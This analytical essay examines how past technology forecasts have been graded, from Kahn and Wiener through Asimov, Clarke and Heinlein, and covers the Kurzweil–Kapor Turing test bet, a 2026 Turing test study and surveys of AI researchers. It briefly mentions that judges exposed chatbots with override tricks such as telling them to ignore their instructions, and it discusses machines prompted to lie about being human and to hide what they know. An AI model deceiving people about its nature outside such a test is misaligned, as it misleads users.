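Kurzweil is one man with one theory of technology, so we can't learn much from his grades about how well people in general foresee inventions decades ahead. Several graders have scored other futurists. The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 using research from the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded. The book has a five-page list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. The forecasts are numbered and share a single deadline, so graders don't have to divide the text into separate predictions, as they did with Kurzweil's.

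Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight mark the list independently. The panellists came from various sciences and had a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds. They gave each forecast a mark of 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay", a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops", just wrong) or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

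Under that rule, if seven panellists said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If one of the seven had said "Bingo" instead, it would pass. The average therefore mixes whether something happened with how much the panel admired the forecast. Muehlhauser has a related objection, that the marks are only ranks and strictly shouldn't be averaged, but he doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

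Another grader's result suggests he is right. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred forecasts alone, trying to be tough, and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. But Rantanen (2007), in a paper that offers a hundred new predictions for 2007 to 2040, counted only about 20 of the old ones as having happened. So the count for the same list runs from about 20 to 74, depending on the grader and on whether forecasts that were close are included.

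The panel's marks also varied by subject. Albright's abstract divides the list into nine fields and gives computers and communication a score of about 80%, while no other field scored above 50%. Albright attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which falling costs make innovation cheaper, so more people can learn and contribute, which keeps the trend going. A less flattering explanation is that the forecasts for computers were too cautious. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argued that anyone who projected the trends of 1966 forward would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicine, as the Hudson Institute did, and too little in electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true whether it arrives in 1999 or 1975, so Kahn and Wiener could have badly underestimated computers and still scored 80% on them.

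Agreement also depended on wording. The panellists agreed closely on "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" and hardly at all on "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". They can also agree because they read a vague forecast the same way. The use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and other purposes was among the four worst-rated forecasts. Read literally, it came true, since the United States had blasted out a crater in Nevada that way in 1962 and the Soviet Union used nuclear explosives in engineering projects into the 1980s. The panel presumably took it to mean routine use. Even a literal reader would have little reason to give credit, though, because nuclear explosives had already been used for excavation when Kahn and Wiener wrote.

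They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers whether they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, or thought that 90 to 95 of them had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so the hundred on the main list must each have been above 83%.

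With 45 hits, a forecaster who said 90% every time would have a Brier score of 0.45, and one who said 65% every time would have 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so Kahn and Wiener look overconfident on either reading. Their best defence is that they deny in the book that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but this is hard to reconcile with offering betting odds.

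### Karnofsky and Luu

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more kindly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that nobody can see that far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, without selecting those who became famous by getting big things right. So Karnofsky chose three writers famous for their science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked a small consultancy, Arb Research, to grade the predictions in their non-fiction.

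Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three's writing outside fiction, and extracted predictions with search software and by hand. With help from contractors, it marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss" and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. It also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change. The work took about eight weeks. Karnofsky kept the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and calculated a hit rate as the share marked right, leaving out those marked "ambiguous or near miss".

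| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke seemed solid to Karnofsky but less exciting, since many of his successes were predictions of modest progress. Heinlein seemed bad, and some of his correct predictions were things like the absence of time travel. Arb's verdict was close to Karnofsky's. Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive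 performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The choice of writers may favor those who predicted well. One reader pointed out that science fiction usually takes decades to become classic, and by then a writer whose future had aged badly might have dropped out of the Big Three. Leaving out the fiction doesn't fully answer this objection, because a writer with good foresight in novels would probably have it in essays too.

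In the same 2022 project that gave Kurzweil 7%, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for *Visions* (1997), or 6% if one half-credit prediction is given full credit. Luu read that book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, to avoid picking out the bad parts. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, got 10% for *Futurewise* (1998), the best score among the futurists Luu could grade. Luu found only a few checkable predictions from Buckminster Fuller, who popularised the geodesic dome, and the space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill, and none were correct.

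In an appendix to the same essay, Luu accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up" by leaving out near misses that should count as misses and by accepting overly generous marks from Arb. Even if every prediction in the "ambiguous or near miss" column counted as wrong, a grader would still have to throw out 18 of Asimov's 23 hits to bring him down to Dixon's level of about 10%. Luu would throw out or reverse many of those hits, but concedes that treating near misses as misses still leaves all three writers well ahead of Wikipedia's futurists. Some of the gap is therefore probably a real difference between the people, and the rest comes from the grading.

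One prediction said that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb marked it "unambiguously right", which is understandable, since musicians, architects and film-makers now do much of their work on computers. Luu would not score it, because "may well" is compatible with any outcome. A third grader could ignore "may well", take the rest literally and mark the prediction wrong, since people hardly ever use anything to its fullest.

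Luu's treatment of this forecast seems right. A reader at the time would have learned little from it except that the author was hopeful about computers.

### Predictions too vague to mark

Refusing to mark vague sentences can leave out evidence of good judgment, though, and the clearest example is John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestseller *Megatrends*. He based his forecasts on how much space newspapers gave to each subject, and nearly all of them were too vague to check. The one concrete prediction that Luu found was wrong, which would make Naisbitt's score 0% with a huge margin of error. Yet Luu thinks Naisbitt had a better general sense of where the world was going than almost anyone else on the list. Luu has even more admiration for some 1990s memos in which Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than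 any operating system. Their predictions have no dates, so they get no score either. Luu's opinion of who understood the future rests largely on predictions like these, which were too imprecise to count in the percentages.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is also mostly too vague to score, but it contains some claims with dates, such as that people would colonise the ocean "long before" the year 2000. If a grader drops the vague claims and scores only those like this one, a writer's score depends on the few times he was specific, which may also be when he was most carried away.

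The word "may" causes a similar problem. Kaku used it often, and Luu left those predictions out. Someone who replied to Luu was annoyed that Luu blames futurists for being too certain while discarding every sentence where they admitted doubt. The same person then decided Luu had a point, because a grader can check a flat statement or score a probability but can't do either with "may". Counting such sentences as correct would also let anyone score 100% by hedging everything.

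Arb was more willing to fill in missing details. Most of the predictions it found had no clear date, so it generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky also reports results for the 25 of the 458 predictions that were difficult, dated and purely about what technology could do. Asimov's hit rate among these is 83%, based on five right and one wrong, with four left out.

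Sometimes a forecast is missing a clear condition. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", cash on delivery, and "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong. A reader argued that it should be marked right because Heinlein meant the technology would be ready as soon as somebody funded it. On that reading, it seems fairer not to mark it at all, because nobody has yet paid to send people to another planet.

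### Whether partly right counts

Arb puts ambiguous predictions and near misses in the same column, and Karnofsky leaves both out. Luu counts near misses as misses and would leave out only the ambiguous predictions. Arb's totals don't separate the two, so the best available check is to treat the whole column each possible way.

| Writer | Column left out | Column counted as wrong | Column counted as right |
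|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last every time, so that part of Karnofsky's verdict is safe. Whether Asimov beat Clarke depends on the column.

Partial credit matters more for some forecasters than for others. The software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, most of them for the next five to ten years. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for what he wrote, and between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%) if he gets credit for being right about the direction of change. Yegge himself thought readers had been too generous.

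Partial credit can determine whether Kahn and Wiener's forecasts score better or worse than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose a forecaster had given each of their hundred innovations a 90% chance. Using Hines's marks, the forecaster's score would be 0.42 if only the clear successes count, which is much worse. If the close ones count as well, it would be 0.22, which is slightly better.

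"Near miss" can mean late, incomplete, or right for the wrong reason, and these deserve different treatment. Someone replying to Luu defended late predictions with the same argument Kurzweil used, that a small miss is much better than a large one. Incomplete predictions are harder to grade. Heinlein expected that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb at first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command post. After a reader objected that no central computer flies the planes, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, and the reader replied that it should be a plain miss. The reader was right, because central control was what Heinlein had predicted.

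Luu gave the futurists low scores even after crediting predictions that came true for reasons other than the ones they stated. Dixon correctly predicted that people who were serious about keeping their data would back it up online, but he thought they would do so because copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppy disks. Much larger portable disks were already common when he wrote. Luu notes that treating the stated reason as part of the prediction would lower many of the futurists' scores further.

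### How hard the prediction was

A hit rate counts easy and hard predictions equally. Arb tried to correct for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got a 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if it was the expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on.

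Heinlein's hit rate fell as difficulty rose, as one would expect, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on all their predictions together. This could be chance, since the numbers are small, or hindsight, since Arb rated difficulty in 2022, when a correct guess looks "prescient" and a wrong one merely silly. The ratings were also open to dispute. Clarke said in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb lowered its rating of that prediction from difficult to middling after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any Clarke prediction left in the strictest group.

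The economist Bryan Caplan's record best shows the problem with comparing forecasters by percentages. He makes public bets with precise terms, and Luu reports that, by Caplan's own count, he has won all 23. He mostly waits for somebody to state an extreme opinion and then bets against it. Luu's scoring makes him the most accurate forecaster in the essay, but Luu adds that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Someone who wanted to know in 1990 what the internet would do would have learned more from Microsoft's memos than from a dozen bets like Caplan's.

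Caplan's 100% record shows good judgement about which opinions are foolish, which is worth knowing but is a different skill from predicting the future. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, points out that one of the bets was at odds of 1 to 100, so winning it was no surprise, but that most were at even odds. If each of the 23 bets had been a coin toss, the chance of winning them all would be about one in eight million. They weren't coin tosses, because Caplan chose opponents whose opinions he thought unrealistic. The odds on a bet depend on what the other person is willing to accept, so a foolish opponent makes an easy forecast look hard.

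One of his wins also shows that partial credit can be applied unevenly. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Graders who give half a mark to a prediction that comes true a month late should also deduct half a mark from one that would have failed with a deadline a month later, but hardly any do.

A better measure of difficulty is what other informed people expected at the time. Suppose Caplan had put the chance of nobody leaving at 95%. His Brier score would be 0.0025. If most experts in 2008 also said 95%, he did no better than they did and deserves no special credit. If they said 50%, their score would be 0.25 and he beat them by almost the largest margin possible. This baseline lets us score safe and risky predictions on the same scale without deciding decades later how surprising each one was, but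 someone has to ask the experts in advance.

### Muehlhauser's review

Almost nobody asked experts at the time how likely old forecasts were to come true. Muehlhauser regretted in 2016 that no poll from 1967 had asked experts how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked more widely at exercises that forecast ten or more years ahead, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many of the forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check some of the precise ones is hard to find. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, and it is often unclear whether they had much reason to care about being accurate. There is usually no baseline to compare their accuracy with, and very few studies can show which methods helped. Muehlhauser also noted that most arguments for or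 against the feasibility of long-range forecasting consist of a few striking examples.

Karnofsky found two other studies, which report overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. He had read only their abstracts, and says that such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were. The same is true of his own 44% and Luu's 3%. Muehlhauser's conclusion holds up very well after the 2022 dispute, since Arb tried to supply the missing baseline by rating difficulty and the two sides still could not agree on what counted as a prediction. Comparisons are more reliable when the same grader marks the same list. For example, it is hard to think of a fair way to mark Kahn and Wiener that would make their forecasts about other fields look as good as the ones about computers.

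Karnofsky's larger argument depends very little on the grades. He thinks that today's forecasts of transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, involve far more work than a novelist's guesses. But even if they were only as good as Heinlein's, which he calls "basically crap", he would still take the idea of a most important century seriously. That may be reasonable when the stakes are so high, but it means that almost no score for the three writers could have counted against him, so the verdict of "fine" supports his argument less than it seems to.

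Luu answers that careful-looking methods don't help if the key number is a guess. Luu's example is a long report prepared for Open Philanthropy, whose probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. A defender of the report replied that this was a modest change for an input that varied by many orders of magnitude. Luu had misread one of the report's figures and published a correction. The disagreement is about whether a model is sound, which can't be settled by grading the predictions of past science fiction writers.

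The main development since then has been an attempt to automate grading. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had language models find and mark the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, using roughly Arb's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run, and a later model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same mark from the model as from Arb. Part of the difference came from the old problem of dividing a text into separate predictions, since the model seems to have merged some statements about space that Arb had counted separately.

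The models generally graded more harshly than Arb, so Spicer changed the instructions a few times to bring their grades closer to Arb's. He expected more examples to raise agreement to about 90%. That would make it affordable to grade hundreds of other authors by a consistent standard, so that differences between authors would no longer come from differences between graders. The standard would still be Arb's, though someone who preferred Luu's could presumably teach it to the same models.

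In 2019 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it would keep making long-range forecasts about its own work and attach a probability to each. It hoped to eventually have better evidence of how feasible such forecasting is, at least in its own case.

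## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test

Everyone who graded Kurzweil or Kahn had to interpret forecasts after their dates had passed. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor tried to settle the meaning of one forecast 27 years before its date. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor predicted that none would. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

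Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on an exam for human-level intelligence rather than a definition of it. Somebody could hold the exam in 2029, and the result would count whatever people then thought intelligence was. Alan Turing had left most of the details open in 1950, including how long the conversation should last and how much the judge should know. Kurzweil later wrote that the rules took months of discussion, and that even "machine" and "human" were hard to define.

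### How a trial works

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) puts a committee of three in charge of the test. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and those two choose a third member to represent the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours by text message, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer and the foils all try to seem human and may lie about their lives.

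Each judge then calls every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, must also equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils. These votes would meet the first condition and fail the second:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
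|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Human, 2 | Human, 2 | Machine, 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | Human, 4 | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | Human, 2 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | Machine, 1 | Machine, 1 | Human, 3 | 1 |

Judges A and B both took Foil 3 for the machine, so the computer fooled them. But its median rank was better than only Foil 3's, so it failed. If Judge A had found the computer slightly more human than Foil 2 and swapped their ranks, the computer and Foil 2 would both have had a median rank of 2, and the computer would have passed.

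The ranking is useful because judges don't have to call exactly one candidate a machine. A judge who is reluctant to call a person a machine could label all four candidates human, and the computer would get credit for fooling that judge. With the ranking, that judge still has to place one candidate last.

The ranking condition is also hard to meet. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the humans, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the one in last place the machine. If the median ranks never tied, the top two candidates would meet the condition, so the computer would have a 50% chance. Ties raise that to 56%. Any computer that meets the ranking condition in this case has also fooled at least two judges, so such a computer would fail only the 44% of trials in which it misses the ranking condition.

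That matters because a session consists of at least three trials, and Kurzweil's rules don't cover how to combine them. If the trials are independent, the perfect impostor has an 18% chance of passing all three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. The rules, read literally, may mean that passing one trial is enough. Kapor's side would presumably disagree, and the same computer could be unlikely to pass or very likely to pass depending on whose reading was adopted.

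### What the two men foresaw

Much of the text deals with ways 2029 might differ from 2002. Judges, foils and committee members must be biological people, as the term was understood in 2001, without genetic or machine enhancement. The computer may emulate neurons but may not contain living ones. The interviews must resemble the instant messaging of 2001, so nobody can argue later that a real test needs voice or video. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his essay for the bet.

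The ban on enhancement now looks awkward because it covers the use of an external computer as well as brain implants, which few people have. A strict reader could use it to exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, and by 2029 that may be most of the people qualified to judge. The sensible reading is that judges and foils must not use AI during the interviews, but the committee will have to choose it.

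The bettors can amend the rules only if they both agree, and only on the grounds that the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or at odds with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. People who disagree about what intelligence is will also disagree about whether a rule serves that aim, so the last ground reopens the question the procedure was supposed to avoid. This does little harm while each man can block a change, but if one of them is unavailable, the power to amend passes to the committee.

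The committee also decides how to break its deadlocks. Three people can't tie on a yes-or-no vote, but the rules do not make a majority sufficient, so the members could deadlock over how to break a deadlock. Standing panels of experts face a similar problem.

The biggest gap in the rules is that they don't require the judges to know anything about AI. The committee must use its "best judgment" in choosing them, and it writes their instructions. Both men's arguments, however, depend on good judges. Kurzweil assumed that the judge would be "competent", and Kapor imagined "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine. Three AI researchers who know how chatbots fail would make the test much harder than three judges without that knowledge.

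### Two announcements that did not settle it

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he did not accept that he had won. He objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language, which in effect restricted the conversation, and that a five-minute conversation was short enough for it to fool naive judges. When he tried the program himself and asked how many marbles were in a bowl after he added two to two, it answered "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the number.

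Kurzweil was much stricter here than when he graded his own predictions for 2009, giving credit for near misses. He may have been unimpressed by the chatbot. But he had also published conditions that it plainly hadn't met, so claiming the money would have looked silly.

In May 2026, Jones and Bergen reported a much stronger result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time and said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who took turns at judging and at playing the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

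Both models were told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a basic prompt, which gave some background about the test and told them to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. The bet would permit the young-person persona, since its rules allow fictional histories and don't limit the instructions given to the computer. Kurzweil might have to explain why he had objected to the 13-year-old but not to this persona, though being a college-age native speaker doesn't excuse strange answers as easily.

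| | The bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 minutes with both at once; 15 in a repeat study |
| Judges | Three people chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person |
| Verdict | Human or machine for each, plus a ranking | Which of the two is the person |
| To pass | Fool two judges and reach the required median rank | Judges do no better than chance |

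The study therefore doesn't meet the bet's conditions on conversation length, number of foils, voting method or choice of judges. Length is probably the most important of these. A typical conversation with one candidate in the five-minute games had eight messages, and a judge in the bet gets 24 times as long with each candidate.

Jones and Bergen partly answered the complaint about length by running 396 more games of 15 minutes each. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, but judges picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. The fall from 73% may reflect the change of model as well as the extra time. Llama is a better guide because it took part in both versions with online judges. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. The experiments therefore give only weak evidence about the effect of another hour and three-quarters.

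They are also inconclusive about expert judges. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. But judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for getting a chatbot to break its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway. Under the rules, a committee that wanted Kapor to win could choose judges who knew these tricks. Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts, practice with feedback, and tests lasting an hour or more.

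Rao (2026) reported the study in the magazine The Week under the headline *AI has passed the Turing test*. The headline is fair if "the Turing test" means the usual short version. If an old forecast says only "a computer will pass the Turing test", a scorer could reasonably mark it true on this evidence, but the bet concerns a different test with the same name and remains unsettled.

### Where the bet stands

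As of late 2026 the bet is still open, and there is no sign that anyone has held a session under its rules. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 but has to find the money for it. The foundation does not have to run more than two of these early sessions. Each early session gives Kurzweil an extra chance, because a single pass wins the bet. A final session is due in 2029, and "by 2029" in the headline means by the end of that year.

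Under the rules, Kapor wins if no computer has passed by then, even if nobody held the test. This is the weakness of specifying a procedure instead of a definition. If nobody carries out the procedure, the official answer is "no" even if every machine on sale could have passed.

The administrator has a mixed record. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern writes that the foundation's betting site never really caught on, was effectively unusable for several years, and should be wound down. Its most famous bet, in which Warren Buffett backed a stock index against hedge funds, ended when his opponent conceded in 2017. Kapor could also concede. An anonymous trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought Kurzweil's best chance was for Kapor to concede without any test. That is only one person's opinion, but a concession would be easier to arrange than a test that needs three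 judges for a day each.

Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 their forecast was 85%. A few months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. The two crowds and dates differ, so the gap may mean little. But the Manifold question resolves Yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and No if it announces that Kapor has. Its traders are therefore forecasting an announcement, as the traders in the North Korean missile contract were, and the criteria don't cover the possibility that the foundation never makes one.

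### What a pass would show

Kapor and Kurzweil each wrote an essay explaining why he expected to win. Kurzweil's main claim about the test is that written language can represent all of human thinking. He argued that a judge can jump from current events to a candidate's childhood to how something feels, so no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test. He expected faster hardware and methods copied from the brain to enable machines to pass.

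Kapor argued that people learn mostly through their bodies, senses and emotions, and that most of this knowledge is never written down. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, because the exam depends on remembering facts. But he thought a machine that had learned from scanned books would fail the Turing test as soon as a judge asked about "the quintessentially human".

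The 2026 experiments count against Kapor on this point. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot the machine. They suggest this is because the models' training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor may have been right that experience is more than what people write about it, but models trained on that writing seem able to fool a stranger for fifteen minutes.

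The study's results also pose a problem for Kurzweil. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o with the basic prompt. GPT-4o is far more capable, so the short test was clearly measuring something other than intelligence. Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

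Kurzweil can reply that this was not the properly designed test he had in mind. That is a good answer if the committee finds demanding judges. If a machine passed against such judges over two hours, that would be strong evidence against Kapor's view of what machines can't do. It would be somewhat weaker evidence that the machine matched people in everything else, such as running a laboratory or planning a project for a year, because people don't do those things in a chat window.

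A failure would show much less, because Kurzweil argues that a machine needs human-level intelligence to pass, and an intelligent machine might still fail. It might be bad at pretending, or its makers might have trained it not to claim to be human. Another Manifold trader predicted that no one would train an AI to lie well enough, although the short tests suggest that a page of instructions makes an AI much better at posing as human.

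The computer that wins Kurzweil's bet may have to spend six hours per trial hiding how much it knows. In the Turing test, one of the most reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that any AI should know, and Kurzweil expects machines to "soar past" human intelligence soon after they reach it. A bet on useful tasks would avoid the need for deception. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered one to Elon Musk, and supporters raised the pot to $500,000. One task was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet beside the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, but Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa wrote.

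## Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

Specific tasks, like the ones Marcus and Wadhwa offered to bet on, are easier to check than human-level intelligence. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues collected a well-known set of dated forecasts about such tasks in a survey in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 (21%) responded.

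The survey had 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people answered about each one. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. A task counted as "feasible" if a top lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, even if no lab wanted to.

Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two methods should give consistent answers but often don't. For composing a top-40 song, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance at ten years, while the median probability given for ten years was 27.5%. To combine the answers, Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points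 and averaged the curves.

### Every task or every job

The survey also asked about human-level AI in two ways. Most respondents forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The rest forecast "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but each time the survey has been run, respondents have forecast that it will come much later.

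| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and say they don't know what explains the gap. One difference is that people in the jobs group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a job that seemed very hard to automate may have made a distant date seem more natural to them.

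The gap between the forecasts for every task and for every job makes any headline date from these surveys hard to grade. If machines meet both standards in 2060, the 2016 respondents were off by one year or by 78, depending on which question a grader uses. Probabilities have the same problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the 2023 survey's median probabilities for 20 years ahead as 30% for every task and 2% for every job. If machines meet both standards by 2043, the Brier scores of those answers are 0.49 and 0.96. If they meet neither, the scores are 0.09 and 0.0004.

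Adamczewski found seven articles that quoted at least one of the two results from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks. He prefers to pool the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking the date they like, but 2073 is 26 years after one group's date and 43 years before the other's, so it would be odd to judge the researchers by it. It seems fairer to score both dates and treat the gap as a sign that respondents had no settled view.

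Other surveys have used narrower definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about AI doing more than 90% of the tasks in an occupational database better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. A grader could check those tasks, though the list is very long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a definition of AGI that excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. Its median date is 2050, slightly later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave for a much harder standard. The difference between the two dates is weak evidence about AI, because different people answered different questions.

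### Two gradings of the 2016 milestones

By 2023, enough of the dates forecast in the 2016 survey had passed for people to start scoring the milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance with the year in which he judged that AI first managed the task. Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities scored the probabilities in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He was writing six and a half years after the survey, but used the probability for five and a half years because a lab can take up to a year to implement a feasible task. If that point fell between two stated years, he took the lower probability, so a milestone with a 10% chance by year five and 50% by year ten became a 10% forecast.

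| | Alexander | Levermore |
|---|---|---|
| What he graded | The year with a 50% chance | The probability at 5.5 years |
| What counted as reached | AI had done it, in his judgement | AI had done it publicly |
| Milestones reached | 11 by June 2023 | 10 by February 2023 |
| Result | Six dates too early, six too late | Brier score of 0.21 |

Alexander's table shows more mixed results than his description of the experts' accuracy as "mind-boggling" suggests. Six milestones arrived before their forecast dates. Eight dates were too early, because three milestones arrived up to a year late and another five, with dates before 2023, had not arrived.

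A better test is whether about half the milestones arrived by their 50% dates. Eleven had dates up to 2023, and by Alexander's marks only two arrived on time, writing a history essay and winning at poker. The definition of "feasible" allows each milestone an extra year, which adds the three late arrivals. Five out of eleven is about what 50% dates should produce, so his verdict of "just right" holds if a grader allows that year.

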